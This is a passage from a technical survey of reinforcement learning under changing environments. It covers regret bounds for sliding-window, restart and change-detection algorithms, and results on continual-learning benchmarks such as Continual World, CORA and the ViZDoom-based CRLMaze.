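At each step, the formula takes the largest change across all pairs of state $s$ and action $a$, then sums these changes over time. Suppose that picking up a medkit in Health Gathering always raised the player's health and now always lowers it. The probability of the old outcome falls from 1 to 0 and that of the new one rises from 0 to 1, so the switch uses 2 units of the budget. A budget of 8 allows four such switches, or a slow drift with the same total change, because the budget does not depend on how abruptly the change happens.

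### How much old data to keep

An agent that discards old data has to relearn what it knew, but one that keeps everything may act on outdated information. A rough calculation shows how to balance these two problems. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent estimates the value of its actions from only the last $W$ steps.

The average of $W$ noisy observations is off by about $1/\sqrt{W}$, which costs the agent about $T/\sqrt{W}$ over $T$ steps. The data in the window are also up to $W$ steps old. Each unit of change misleads the agent until the old data drop out of the window, so the whole budget costs at most about $W \cdot B$. Together:

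$$\text{loss}(W) \approx \frac{T}{\sqrt{W}} + W \cdot B$$

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. The two are equal when $W^{3/2} = T/B$, or $W = (T/B)^{2/3}$, and each term is then $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. For $T$ = 1,000,000 and $B$ = 8, the window is 2,500 steps:

| Window | Loss from noise | Loss from old data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 63,200 | 2,000 | 65,200 |
| 2,500 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
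| 25,000 | 6,300 | 200,000 | 206,300 |

Minimizing the loss exactly gives a window of about 1,575, but the loss there is only 6% lower. The best window depends on $B$, which the agent usually does not know.

No algorithm can avoid a loss of this order in the worst case. Suppose the environment uses its budget of 8 on 400 reward changes of 0.02, one every 2,500 steps. After 2,500 observations the agent's estimates are still uncertain by about 0.02, so it can barely detect one change before the next occurs. It loses about 0.02 per step, or about 20,000 in total, matching $B^{1/3}T^{2/3}$.

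Large, rare changes are easier to handle. An agent loses about $\sqrt{L}$ when learning a fixed problem for $L$ steps, so one that starts from scratch after each of $N$ evenly spaced changes loses about $N\sqrt{T/N} = \sqrt{NT}$ in total. For the four medkit switches this is 2,000, a tenth of the earlier figure. The agent has to know or detect when the changes happen to achieve this.

### Sliding windows and scheduled restarts

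This calculation understates the difficulty of full reinforcement learning, where the agent must also explore and plan ahead. The bounds therefore include the number of states $S$, the number of actions $A$ and, for problems divided into episodes, the number of steps per episode $H$. The $\tilde{O}$ notation hides constants and logarithmic factors.

SWUCRL2-CW, which Cheung and colleagues published in 2020, is a sliding-window method. According to *Non-Stationarity in RL*, it estimates rewards and transitions from the last $W$ steps, works out a range of plausible models around those estimates, and plans with the most favourable one. This optimism makes the agent try actions that it knows little about. Under drift, however, the range can become too narrow and leave only models in which some states take extremely long to reach, so the algorithm deliberately widens it. Its regret is at most

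$$\tilde{O}\left((D_{\max}(B_r+B_p))^{1/4}\, S^{2/3} A^{1/2}\, T^{3/4}\right)$$

where $D_{\max}$ limits how many steps the agent needs, on average, to get from any state to any other by the fastest route. The bound assumes that such a limit exists and that someone has chosen the window and the widening to suit the budget. Its dependence on time, $T^{3/4}$, is worse than the $T^{2/3}$ of the rough calculation.

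RestartQ-UCB (Mao et al., 2022) is a form of Q-learning with a bonus for rarely tried actions. It discards everything it has learned and restarts at fixed times, so its data are never older than the interval between restarts and the same trade-off applies. *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning* (Papadimitriou and Peng, 2023) gives the algorithm's regret as $\tilde{O}(S^{1/3}A^{1/3}B^{1/3}HT^{2/3})$, which has the same dependence on $B$ and $T$ as the rough calculation. The guarantee covers tasks with finitely many states and actions and fixed-length episodes, and the restart schedule has to be set using a budget known in advance.

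*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* criticises scheduled full restarts because they discard knowledge that may still be correct and happen even when the current policy still works. Its partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced dynamic regret by up to 91% relative to RestartQ-UCB. That is the largest improvement among its test environments, and the gain may be smaller elsewhere because keeping old estimates helps only where they remain roughly right.

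### Learning without knowing the budget

One way to do without $B$ is to try several windows. BORL, an extension of SWUCRL2-CW, divides time into blocks and runs the algorithm with one combination of window and widening in each. It uses the reward from each block to favour the combinations that do well. If each candidate window is twice as long as the last, about twenty cover a million steps. *Non-Stationarity in RL* reports that BORL achieves the same bound as SWUCRL2-CW does with well-chosen settings.

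Wei and Luo (2021) claimed a better rate for MASTER, which takes a learning algorithm with a proven guarantee for fixed environments and runs copies of it for different lengths of time on a random schedule. If the results are too poor to fit that guarantee, MASTER treats the environment as changed and restarts. For $K$ episodes and $N$ abrupt changes, its published bound is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{SAH^5NK})$, and it does not need $N$ as an input.

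Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, report an error in the proof of MASTER's bound. MASTER randomly decides when to start each copy. The proof needs the probability of a start at a particular moment, given that no restart has happened yet, but it uses the unconditional probability. The two differ because earlier random draws affect whether a restart has happened. Gerogiannis and colleagues believe that the error cannot be fixed. Their objection leaves the bound unproven but does not show that MASTER exceeds it. They also calculate that MASTER needs at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes in tabular problems before its test can trigger, so even a correct proof would mean little in practice.

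Their method, DARLING, looks for changes directly. At regular intervals it runs a probing episode, in which the agent acts at random and only the change detector uses the data. The detector keeps a separate record of rewards and next states for every combination of state, action and step. When the average in any record shifts by more than chance would explain, DARLING erases everything and restarts the learning algorithm.

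Its regret is at most $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{SAH^3NK})$, and Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound depends on two assumptions:

- Random actions must reach every state, at every step of the episode, with at least some fixed probability. A state behind a long sequence of correct moves would make this probability tiny.
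- Changes must be far enough apart for the detector to collect enough samples between them. The environment with 400 small changes would probably break this rule, because detecting a change of 0.02 takes roughly as many observations as there are steps before the next one.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested DARLING on ten small benchmarks for 50,000 episodes each, with up to 659 changes on average. It earned more reward than every competitor under abrupt changes and still performed well under gradual drift. Most of these tests violated the two assumptions, which is encouraging for the method but means that the theorem does not explain the results.

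### The cost of updating after a small change

Regret measures lost reward, not computing time. Papadimitriou and Peng asked how much computation an agent needs to update its knowledge when told exactly what has changed. In their setting, the agent has already solved a problem with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps. Then two transition probabilities change for a single action in a single state. The agent only has to keep a rough estimate of the reward the best policy can earn from the start.

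They proved that, in the worst case, each such update takes time of about $S \times A \times H$, unless a conjecture called the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. This is about as long as reading the whole problem again, so they suggest that restarting may be better than updating. Adding a new action to a state takes much less time, and the time depends on the number of steps and the required accuracy. A new action can only raise the best achievable reward, whereas a changed probability can raise or lower it.

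The proof builds on a problem about overlapping sets. Given $n$ sets $B_1, \dots, B_n$ and $n$ sets $C_1, \dots, C_n$, all drawn from a small pool of elements, the task is to tell whether some $C_j$ lies entirely inside some $B_i$ or whether every pair overlaps only slightly. If SETH holds, no algorithm does this much faster than comparing all $n^2$ pairs. Papadimitriou and Peng turn the sets into a game. The agent picks a set $B_i$, lands on a random element of it, and earns a reward if that element belongs to the current $C_j$. The best achievable reward therefore depends on the largest overlap between $C_j$ and any $B_i$. Replacing $C_1$ with each later $C_j$ in turn takes only slightly more than $n$ small changes to the game in total, because each set is small. If the agent could process each change in far fewer than $n$ steps, it would solve the set problem faster than SETH allows.

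$k$-SAT is the problem of finding true or false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of clauses, each with at most $k$ variables. SETH, now known to be false, states that as $k$ grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying all $2^n$ combinations. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic independently published much faster algorithms, which refute the weaker exponential time hypothesis (ETH). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that SETH implies ETH, so SETH is therefore false too.

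Papadimitriou and Peng's theorem is still correct, but it no longer shows that updates take a lot of computation. They may still do so even if the theorem's hypothesis is false, and the new algorithms don't provide a fast way to update. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

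The lower bound could be restored by deriving it from a conjecture that has not been refuted. One candidate is the orthogonal vectors conjecture, which Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes is still open. Under this conjecture, given two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, it takes nearly $n^2$ time to find a vector from each list such that the two have no 1 in the same position. Someone would still need to show that this conjecture makes the set problem hard, because the original argument for that hardness assumes SETH.

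A second candidate, the satisfiability hypothesis, looks less useful. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many results based on ETH survive, slightly weakened, under this older conjecture from 1990. But the conjecture is compatible with the new algorithms, so it cannot replace the claim that $k$-SAT takes nearly $2^n$ time, which the updating result needs. Brunner and colleagues add that a version of SETH for clauses of unlimited length is still open.

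### Limits of the guarantees

Most of these results concern tabular problems, in which the agent keeps a separate entry for every state. The bounds quickly become uninformative as the table grows. With a million states, eight actions, episodes of 100 steps and a budget of 8, RestartQ-UCB's bound falls below $T$, the most that any agent could lose, only after about $6 \times 10^{13}$ steps, ignoring the hidden constants. A ViZDoom screen can show far more than a million different images. DARLING also has a version for larger problems, in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on a known list of features, but an agent that learns from pixels has to discover its features.

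The variation budget also does not measure changes in observation. If the wall textures in Health Gathering change, $B_r$ and $B_p$ stay at zero when measured on the game's hidden state, although a network trained on the old textures may fail. Treating each image as a state does not help, because the new images would be states the agent has never visited, so it would have no old estimates to correct.

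Worst-case bounds also do not account for transfer between similar conditions. Suppose medkits switch between healing and poisonous twenty times. DARLING's bound grows with the number of changes, even when a change brings back an earlier condition, and the algorithm's restarts erase what the agent knew. An agent that stored one policy for each version would need to learn only twice, and afterwards would only need to recognise which version it faced.

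## Experiments on fixed sequences of tasks

Most benchmarks for retention and transfer train one agent on a fixed list of tasks, one after another. Each task gets the same number of steps, the switches are abrupt, and the researcher regularly tests the agent on the whole list. The agent usually receives a signal when the task changes. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists known task boundaries and identical state and action spaces across tasks among the field's common assumptions.

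*Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports a typical result from four car-parking tasks. The agents first trained on perpendicular parking for 500,000 steps, then on diagonal parking. Their success at diagonal parking rose, while their success at perpendicular parking collapsed. PPO and Drama, an agent that learns a model of its environment, forgot after the switches. SAC kept its old skills as long as its replay buffer held enough samples from the earlier tasks, so buffer size can affect a forgetting score as much as the learning algorithm does.

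### Continual World

Wołczyk and colleagues built Continual World in 2021 from ten tasks in Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for a robot arm. In three of them, the arm pushes an object, and in the others it uses a hammer, closes a faucet, pulls with a stick, presses a handle, puts an object on a shelf, closes a window and unplugs a peg. The agent receives 12 numbers that give the positions of the gripper and the objects, and outputs four that move the arm and gripper. These numbers have the same format in every task, so they do not identify the task.

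Each task lasts a million steps. The sequence CW10 runs the ten tasks once, and CW20 runs them twice in the same order, for 20 million steps in total. A run of CW20 took about 100 hours on an eight-core computer without a graphics processor.

Every agent used SAC, which trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate their return. At each task switch, the researchers emptied the replay buffer and gave the agent a new output layer, or head, for the new task. During tests, the agent used the head for the task being tested. The agents therefore received both task boundaries and task labels.

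Continual World compared fine-tuning with seven continual-learning methods, including EWC and PackNet. L2 penalises all weight changes equally, while EWC, MAS and VCL estimate which weights matter most. Perfect Memory keeps all past experience in the buffer, and A-GEM adjusts each update so that it interferes less with stored samples. The table gives average results on CW20 over 20 runs. Its last column is the sum of final success and forgetting, which equals the average success rate on each task at the end of that task's training.

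| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Forward transfer | Success when just trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 | 0.19 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | −0.71 | 0.45 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.01 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0.51 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 | 0.62 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.80 |

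Fine-tuning learned new tasks almost as well as PackNet but forgot almost everything from earlier ones. L2, VCL, MAS and EWC forgot very little, but they learned new tasks more slowly than a fresh agent. Only PackNet combined low forgetting with positive transfer, and it transferred no more than fine-tuning. PackNet and fine-tuning both fell well short of a transfer score of 0.46, which the researchers estimated an agent could achieve by reusing a single earlier task well.

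On the second pass through the ten tasks, every method showed less forward transfer than on the first, even though the agents had already trained on every task. Forward transfer fell from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. The researchers suggested that the networks had lost plasticity, or that the continual-learning methods hindered exploration.

They also tried sequences of three tasks, choosing a first task that helped with the third and a second task that helped it less or hurt it. The second task reduced the benefit of the first, even for PackNet, which had protected the first task's weights. An agent may therefore need to remember old tasks to learn new ones quickly, as well as to repeat the old ones.

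Joint training on all tasks reached only 0.51, or 0.65 with normalised rewards. PackNet did better, so joint training was not an upper limit here. One likely reason is that tasks with different reward scales compete when a network learns them together.

### Which part of the agent carries the transfer

A year later Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the source of transfer. They trained agents on one task and then another, for all 100 ordered pairs of the ten tasks, including each task followed by itself. At the switch they kept some parts of the agent (the actor's weights, the critic's weights or the exploration policy) and reset the others. To keep the exploration policy, they let the old policy choose the actions for the first 10,000 steps of the new task, which SAC normally takes at random.

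| Carried over | Average forward transfer | Pairs with clear gains | Pairs with clear losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | 0.06 | 30 | 5 |
| Exploration policy | 0.09 | 28 | 9 |
| Critic | 0.20 | 54 | 5 |
| All three | 0.35 | 70 | 1 |

The critic contributed most, and the three separate gains add up to the combined gain, which suggests that the effects are largely independent. But the critic's weights had to remain trainable. Freezing all but its last layer reduced transfer to −1.29 and produced a loss on every pair. The critic's features were useful only as a starting point for training, whereas image classifiers often reuse frozen features successfully.

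On the long sequences, the agent tried all its earlier policies on each new task and explored with the one that earned the most reward. This raised EWC's forward transfer from 0.03 to 0.25 on CW10 and from −0.14 to 0.28 on CW20, but barely changed PackNet's. EWC probably gained more on CW20 because an earlier policy has already learned each task in the second half of that sequence.

ClonEx-SAC, which combines this exploration with rehearsal, reached a final success rate of 0.87 on CW20. Its forward transfer was 0.54, close to a new reference value of 0.55 that accounts for the better exploration. Some of the poor transfer in 2021 therefore came from agents starting each task with an empty buffer and random actions, rather than from a lack of useful knowledge in the network.

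*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) argues that consecutive tasks in Continual World can have conflicting physics, so no single model of the world fits them all. Its benchmark, Continual Bench, places six tasks side by side in one space with shared physics. Continual World also tests only whether agents reuse weights and features, not whether they can combine learned behaviours. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) ends its sequence with a task composed of earlier ones and measures forward transfer only on that task.

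### CORA and unseen levels

Continual World agents never see an image, and in both passes they practise the tasks on which the researchers later test them. Powers and colleagues designed CORA, also from 2021, around agents that learn from pixels, and in several of its sequences the test conditions differ from the training conditions:

- The Atari sequence has six games, with 50 million frames per visit and five cycles through the list. The games are deterministic, so agents train and test in the same environment.
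- The Procgen sequence has six games, with 5 million frames per visit and five cycles. Agents train on 200 levels of each game and face the full range of generated levels in tests.
- The MiniHack sequence has 15 navigation tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack. Agents train on an easier version of each task and take the test on a harder one.
- CHORES consists of four sequences of household tasks in a realistic simulator. Three of them vary the room, the type of task or the object, and the fourth tests agents in situations they have not met. The agent receives a picture of its goal next to its current view.

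The baselines were IMPALA on its own, EWC, online EWC, Progress & Compress (P&C), and CLEAR, which replays old experience and trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs. Higher numbers in the table mean more forgetting, and a dash marks combinations the researchers did not run.

| Method | Atari | Procgen | MiniHack |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 5.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| EWC | 0.7 | 2.5 | – |
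| Online EWC | 3.9 | 2.2 | – |
| P&C | 4.4 | 0.8 | – |
| CLEAR | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

EWC forgot least on Atari and most on Procgen, so a ranking from one set of games may not hold for another. CLEAR did well on Atari, Procgen and MiniHack, but as with the agents in Continual World, better memory did not lead to more transfer. Its zero-shot transfer score on MiniHack was 3.1, against 4.3 for IMPALA. Much of the transfer on MiniHack was between the first five tasks, which all take place in similar rooms.

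CLEAR generalised poorly. On Procgen, it overfitted to the training levels of Dodgeball and Fruitbot and failed to learn Bigfish, which the other methods did learn. On MiniHack, it scored much lower in testing than in training on every task, and it struggled to learn the later tasks. Testing only on the training levels would have missed much of this.

In CHORES, the agents learned a little of each sequence's first task and almost nothing afterwards, except in the sequence that varied the type of task. They did not generalise to unseen situations. Transfer scores ranged from −8.0 to 8.1, but returns were so low that these scores are weak evidence about transfer, as Powers and colleagues acknowledge.

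### Learning from recorded play

Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas (2025) removed exploration in *A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks*. They recorded 10 hours of people playing in 16 three-dimensional mazes, about 2,800 attempts. At each stage, the agent learns to imitate the recordings from one maze, without playing. A sequence consists of four mazes that differ in which doors are open and whether the player can jump over the blocks. Some mazes return later in the same sequence. The recordings also include images, but the agents in the experiments used positions and a coarse depth map.

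The researchers tested ten methods on six sequences, with three runs each. The table shows final success rates in per cent for eight of the methods, first averaged over the six sequences and then for AR2, a sequence of large mazes.

| Method | Average | AR2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy frozen after the first maze | 60.7 | 65.1 |
| One policy, fine-tuned | 70.7 | 35.3 |
| EWC | 72.7 | 39.6 |
| One policy, trained on all recordings so far | 83.9 | 75.5 |
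| New policy for each maze, trained from scratch | 87.7 | 84.0 |
| New policy for each maze, fine-tuned from the last | 89.6 | 86.9 |
| HiSPO | 87.8 | 88.3 |
| Progressive neural networks | 93.3 | 94.4 |

For each new maze, progressive neural networks freeze the existing network and add a new part that can use the frozen parts. They scored highest but also grew fastest. HiSPO adds weights only when the existing ones can't fit a new maze well enough.

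Fine-tuning caused far less forgetting here than on Continual World, so EWC, which is designed to limit forgetting, improved on fine-tuning by only two points. The mazes resemble each other, and a policy trained on one often works in another. The exception is AR2, which starts with blocks too high to jump and ends with low ones. A policy trained only on its last maze succeeded in 32.4% of attempts across the sequence. Fine-tuning did little better, and an agent that stopped learning after the first maze outperformed both.

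### Repeating the sequence

Continual World and CORA both repeat tasks. Poole and colleagues (2026) also repeated tasks, using three sequences of five, to see how forgetting develops over several cycles. In Flappy Bird the gap between the pipes narrows from task to task, and in Catcher the falling objects speed up. The third sequence uses a MiniHack room, and later tasks add darkness, monsters, traps and finally all three. Agents trained on each task for 300,000 steps and went through each sequence four times without resetting their weights. All were based on DQN, most with a buffer of only 50,000 samples.

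Many agents alternated between forgetting and recovery. At the start of the second cycle, plain DQN lost some of its skill at the first room task while practising it, probably because its buffer still held samples from the fifth task. An agent whose buffer could hold a full cycle started well and began to forget only in the fourth cycle. A single pass through the tasks would not have shown either effect.

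Poole and colleagues tested a remedy that stores the network's return estimates for old situations and penalises later changes to them. The basic version, Qreg, failed completely in some runs on the room tasks. If the agent had not learned the first task properly, the method preserved its bad estimates. An improved version, Qreg+NWLU, collects samples throughout training, refreshes the estimates for the current task and applies the penalty from the start. The table shows returns in the room sequence, averaged over the five tasks and four cycles.

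| Method | Average return |
|---|---|
| L2 | 0.55 |
| DQN | 0.60 |
| Qreg | 0.64 |
| PackNet | 0.68 |
| EWC | 0.72 |
| Double DQN | 0.77 |
| Qreg+NWLU | 0.91 |

Double DQN, a standard variant of DQN that overestimates returns less, outperformed EWC and PackNet even though it has no mechanism against forgetting. Some of what looks like forgetting may therefore be instability in the underlying algorithm.

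The success of Qreg+NWLU also seems to contradict the 2022 finding that penalising changes to the critic harms learning. On CW10, even a small penalty reduced final performance from 0.82 to 0.77. But DQN has no separate actor, and Poole and colleagues did not test their method on algorithms that have one. Their tasks also change only slightly from one to the next.

Lillo and Cheney (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Optimization*, measured how fast agents regain a skill. They trained agents on five small grid-world tasks, later returned to them and counted the steps an agent needed to reach 90% of the best success rate that agents trained from scratch achieved on average. Their method, TeLAPA, stores roughly 256 varied policies for each task. When a task arrives, it briefly trains some of them and continues with the most promising.

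| Method | Steps to regain the target (millions) | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 7.75 | −0.28 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.55 | −0.26 |
| EWC | 5.58 | −0.01 |
| One stored policy per task | 5.49 | −0.05 |
| TeLAPA | 3.35 | −0.30 |

TeLAPA had the worst backward transfer of these methods, so a final test of old skills would rank it last, but it recovered those skills fastest. The confidence intervals are wide, at about two million steps either way, and TeLAPA reached the target during initial training on only half the tasks. It also took 1.3 times as long to run as fine-tuning.

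### Announced switches and finite lists

With a fixed list of tasks, the researcher can test every old skill at any time and train a fresh agent on each task for comparison. This makes the design well suited to measuring retention and transfer between known tasks.

The announced switch is a larger restriction, because many methods depend on it. PackNet uses it to freeze weights, ClonEx-SAC to try its old policies, and Sun and colleagues' method to choose among the previous network, a network that combines earlier knowledge and a random one. None of these results shows whether an agent would detect a change without being told. Some agents run without the signal. Meinert and colleagues point out that CLEAR received neither task labels nor boundaries in CORA. But Atari and Procgen games look so different that the screen identifies the task, and in CHORES the goal image does. MiniHack is a harder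 test, because its tasks share graphics.

Fixed task sequences do not cover gradual change. Without a boundary between tasks, the agent cannot know when to freeze weights or add a head. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that Continual World in its current form cannot test algorithms for continuous drift.

PackNet also requires the number of tasks to be fixed in advance, because it gives each task a fixed share of the network. Longer sequences help to show where methods begin to fail. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark for teams of agents, extends the sequence to 100 tasks, or 10 billion steps, which take about four hours on one GPU. Performance declined gradually as the number of tasks grew. Wołczyk and colleagues think that researchers may need unbounded sequences to study agents that run out of capacity and have to choose what to forget.

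## ViZDoom and CRLMaze: one task whose appearance changes

If a researcher keeps a task and its rules fixed and changes only how the world looks, a drop in reward after the change shows how much the agent's behaviour depended on the old images. *Continual Reinforcement Learning in 3D Non-stationary Environments* (Lomonaco, Culurciello and colleagues, 2019) takes this approach in CRLMaze, a benchmark built on ViZDoom.

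### An engine that researchers can edit

An agent in ViZDoom responds to the screen image with key presses and mouse movements. A scenario consists of a map and a script. Researchers draw the map, with its walls, textures and objects, in free editors made by the Doom community. The script sets what happens, what ends an episode and what earns reward. Researchers can therefore change the wall textures without changing the rules.

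Kempka and colleagues measured ViZDoom running at nearly 7,000 low-resolution frames per second on a single processor core, about 200 times the game's normal speed of 35. The engine can also pause until the agent acts, and it is deterministic in this mode. Researchers can therefore do long runs with several changes and repeat them exactly.

Agents usually hold each action for several frames. After 600,000 training steps in a simple shooting scenario, an agent that chose a new action on every frame averaged 51.5 points, while one that skipped four frames between choices averaged 82.2. Any comparison of adapting agents has to keep the number of skipped frames constant.

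Recent studies mostly use ViZDoom as a set of fixed tests. *GameWAM* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that predicts both future images and its own actions, and reports its average reward over 50 episodes on each of four maps. *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026) also averages over 50 episodes per map. *HASARD* (2025), a ViZDoom benchmark for agents that must respect a safety limit while earning reward, leaves continual and transfer learning to future work. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) does vary a task's appearance. Its agent has to find a card or a skull in a square room whose wall textures differ between a "seen" and an "unseen" version. This split measures transfer to new walls, not adaptation.

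### Withholding the game's internal data

The game engine stores the exact position of every object, and ViZDoom can pass much of this information to the agent. *ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) lists the distance to each pixel, a label for each visible object with its position and direction of movement, and a top-down map. A vision-only test must withhold all of these, because an agent that receives any of them no longer has to work it out from the image.

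In the 2016 and 2017 competitions, in which programs fought each other in Doom, entrants could train with all of the game's internal data. During matches the organisers blocked that data, and the programs received only the screen and the status information that a human player also has, such as health and ammunition. This rule is sensible because it allows training with object labels, which may help a network learn to see, but still requires the finished agent to recognise objects by itself.

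Some experiments that look vision-only give the agent additional inputs. In a maze version of Health Gathering, Kempka and colleagues gave the agent its health and the current tic number as separate inputs alongside the image. The agent in *From Sparse to Dense* receives depth as well as colour.

### One maze, twelve maps

In CRLMaze the agent walks through a maze, collecting brick columns and avoiding flaming lanterns. It gains 100 points for each column and loses 200 for each lantern it touches. It also gains 0.7 for moving forward, which encourages exploration. An episode lasts 1,000 tics and begins with 75 columns and 50 lanterns. New ones appear throughout to replace those the agent touches. The agent starts at one of several fixed points, facing a random direction, and can turn left, turn right or go forward. It has no memory of earlier images.

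Each of the four scenarios has three maps with the same layout:

- **Light** changes the illumination and how far the agent can see before everything fades to black.
- **Texture** changes the walls.
- **Object** changes the shapes and colours of the columns and lanterns.
- **All** combines the three kinds of change.

Unlike the others, Light removes information as well as changing how things look, because a distant column no longer appears in the image when visibility is shorter. Lomonaco and colleagues found it one of the hardest scenarios, though they note that it might seem one of the easiest.

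The agent trains on the three maps in order, for 300 episodes each in Light and Texture and 500 each in Object and All. The switches are abrupt, and the agent is not told about them. After each map, the researchers test the agent for 100 episodes on every map in the scenario, including those it has not yet reached. The learning algorithm is A2C, run on 20 parallel copies of the current map. It stores no old experience, so the agent cannot practise on a map again after leaving it.

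### A change detector built from rewards

Lomonaco and colleagues had the agent infer the moment of a switch from its own rewards. Their detector keeps two moving averages of the reward per episode, a short one over the last 6 episodes ($r^s$) and a long one over the last 50 ($r^l$). If the short average falls far enough below the long one, the agent switches on the penalty used in EWC:

$$L = L_{\text{A2C}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k F_k(\theta_k - \theta^*_k)^2, \qquad \lambda = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } r^s - r^l \le \eta\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

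Here $L_{\text{A2C}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $\theta_k$ is a current weight, $\theta^*_k$ is its saved value, $F_k$ estimates how much that weight mattered, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the penalty. The threshold $\eta$ is negative. The agent cannot estimate how much its weights mattered for the old map once that map is gone, so it makes the estimate at regular intervals and uses the latest one.

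Suppose an agent has been earning 600 points per episode and a switch cuts this to 300. With the threshold of −60 used in Object, the detector behaves as follows:

| Episodes since the switch | Short average | Long average | Gap | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 594 | −44 | Off |
| 2 | 500 | 588 | −88 | On |
| 6 | 300 | 564 | −264 | On |
| 40 | 300 | 360 | −60 | On |
| 41 | 300 | 354 | −54 | Off |

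The detector reacts within two episodes. It turns off after about 40 because the long average has fallen to the level of the poor results, even though the agent in this example has not recovered at all. While the penalty is on, it also holds the weights near their old values when the agent most needs to learn something new.

The detector can miss a slow decline. If reward falls by a constant $d$ points per episode, the two averages settle $22d$ points apart, so a threshold of −60 is reached only if reward falls by at least 2.7 points per episode. An agent could lose 1,000 points over 500 episodes, at 2 per episode, without triggering the detector. CRLMaze contains only abrupt switches, which suit this detector.

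Lomonaco and colleagues also point out that the detector misses a change of map if the agent's old skills help on the new one, because its reward keeps rising. Training may still be damaging what the agent could do on the old map. They suggest having the agent reconstruct its current image or predict the next one, since these tasks may make changes in appearance more obvious.

A reward-based detector could also flag a change when the environment has stayed the same. When Kempka and colleagues trained their medkit agent in an unchanging maze, its average score suddenly dropped and recovered three times, for reasons they could not identify. Lomonaco and colleagues see a possible benefit in such false alarms, because the penalty might steady an unstable learner.

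### What the benchmark found

The researchers compared the detector with three other agents that trained on the maps in order. One simply continued training. Another applied EWC and was told when each map ended. The third applied EWC at fixed times, regardless of when the maps changed. Each agent ran ten times in each scenario. The table gives the lower-triangle average $A$ for each scenario. The last column gives the final average performance across all four scenarios, calculated from the published matrices.

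| Agent | Light | Texture | Object | All | Mean $A$ | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told of changes | 182 | 574 | **793** | **464** | 503 | 202 |
| Change detector | 132 | **576** | 691 | 400 | 449 | 173 |
| Fixed-time EWC | **217** | 487 | 464 | 276 | 361 | 148 |
| Continued training | 124 | 500 | 497 | 326 | 362 | 155 |

On average, the detector recovered more than half of the advantage of knowing about the switches, but the best method varied by scenario. Fixed-time EWC did best in Light, the detector led by less than 2 points in Texture, and the agent told about the switches did best in Object and All. Lomonaco and colleagues suggest that frequent penalties help in Light because they stabilise learning even when nothing has changed.

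The large spreads on the published means, such as 503 ± 220 and 449 ± 211, are the standard deviations of the four scenario scores. They reflect how much the scenarios differ in difficulty, not whether another ten runs would give the same ranking. Variation between runs is reported only for the individual matrix entries, where it often reaches several hundred points. If those entries are treated as independent, which is a rough assumption, the best and second-best agents are less than two standard errors apart in every scenario. But in Object, the told agent leads continued training by about 300 points, which is much more than variation between runs would explain.

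An average can also hide very uneven results. These are the scores of the agent that simply continued training in Light:

| | Test on map 1 | Test on map 2 | Test on map 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on map 1 | 93 | −460 | 144 |
| After training on map 2 | −987 | 528 | −842 |
| After training on map 3 | −892 | 1,063 | 938 |

Its $A$ is the mean of the six entries on and below the diagonal, 743/6, or about 124. The agent barely learned the first map and later scored worse on it than it would have by touching nothing, but training on the third map doubled its score on the second. It averages 370 over the three final tests, against 166 for the told agent, although the told agent has the higher $A$.

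Every agent struggled to keep old skills. In Texture, all four scored between 1,150 and 1,415 on the second map just after training on it, but below −150 on it after training on the third. The agents that used EWC forgot almost as much in this scenario as the one that did not. Continued training gave the highest score on the final map in three of the four scenarios, which fits the idea that the EWC penalty slows new learning.

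The detector's result is less general than it looks, for two reasons. First, the researchers chose settings for each agent and scenario to maximise the final $A$. The detector's threshold ranged from −50 in Texture to −100 in All, so it was fitted to the changes it had to detect. Second, the agent re-estimated the importance of its weights every 100 episodes in Light, Texture and Object. Because each map lasted 300 or 500 episodes, one estimate fell at each switch. Fixed-time EWC used the same intervals, so its estimates also coincided with the switches, although its name suggests a schedule set without regard to them. If the changes had come at irregular times, both agents would often have had older estimates when a change occurred.

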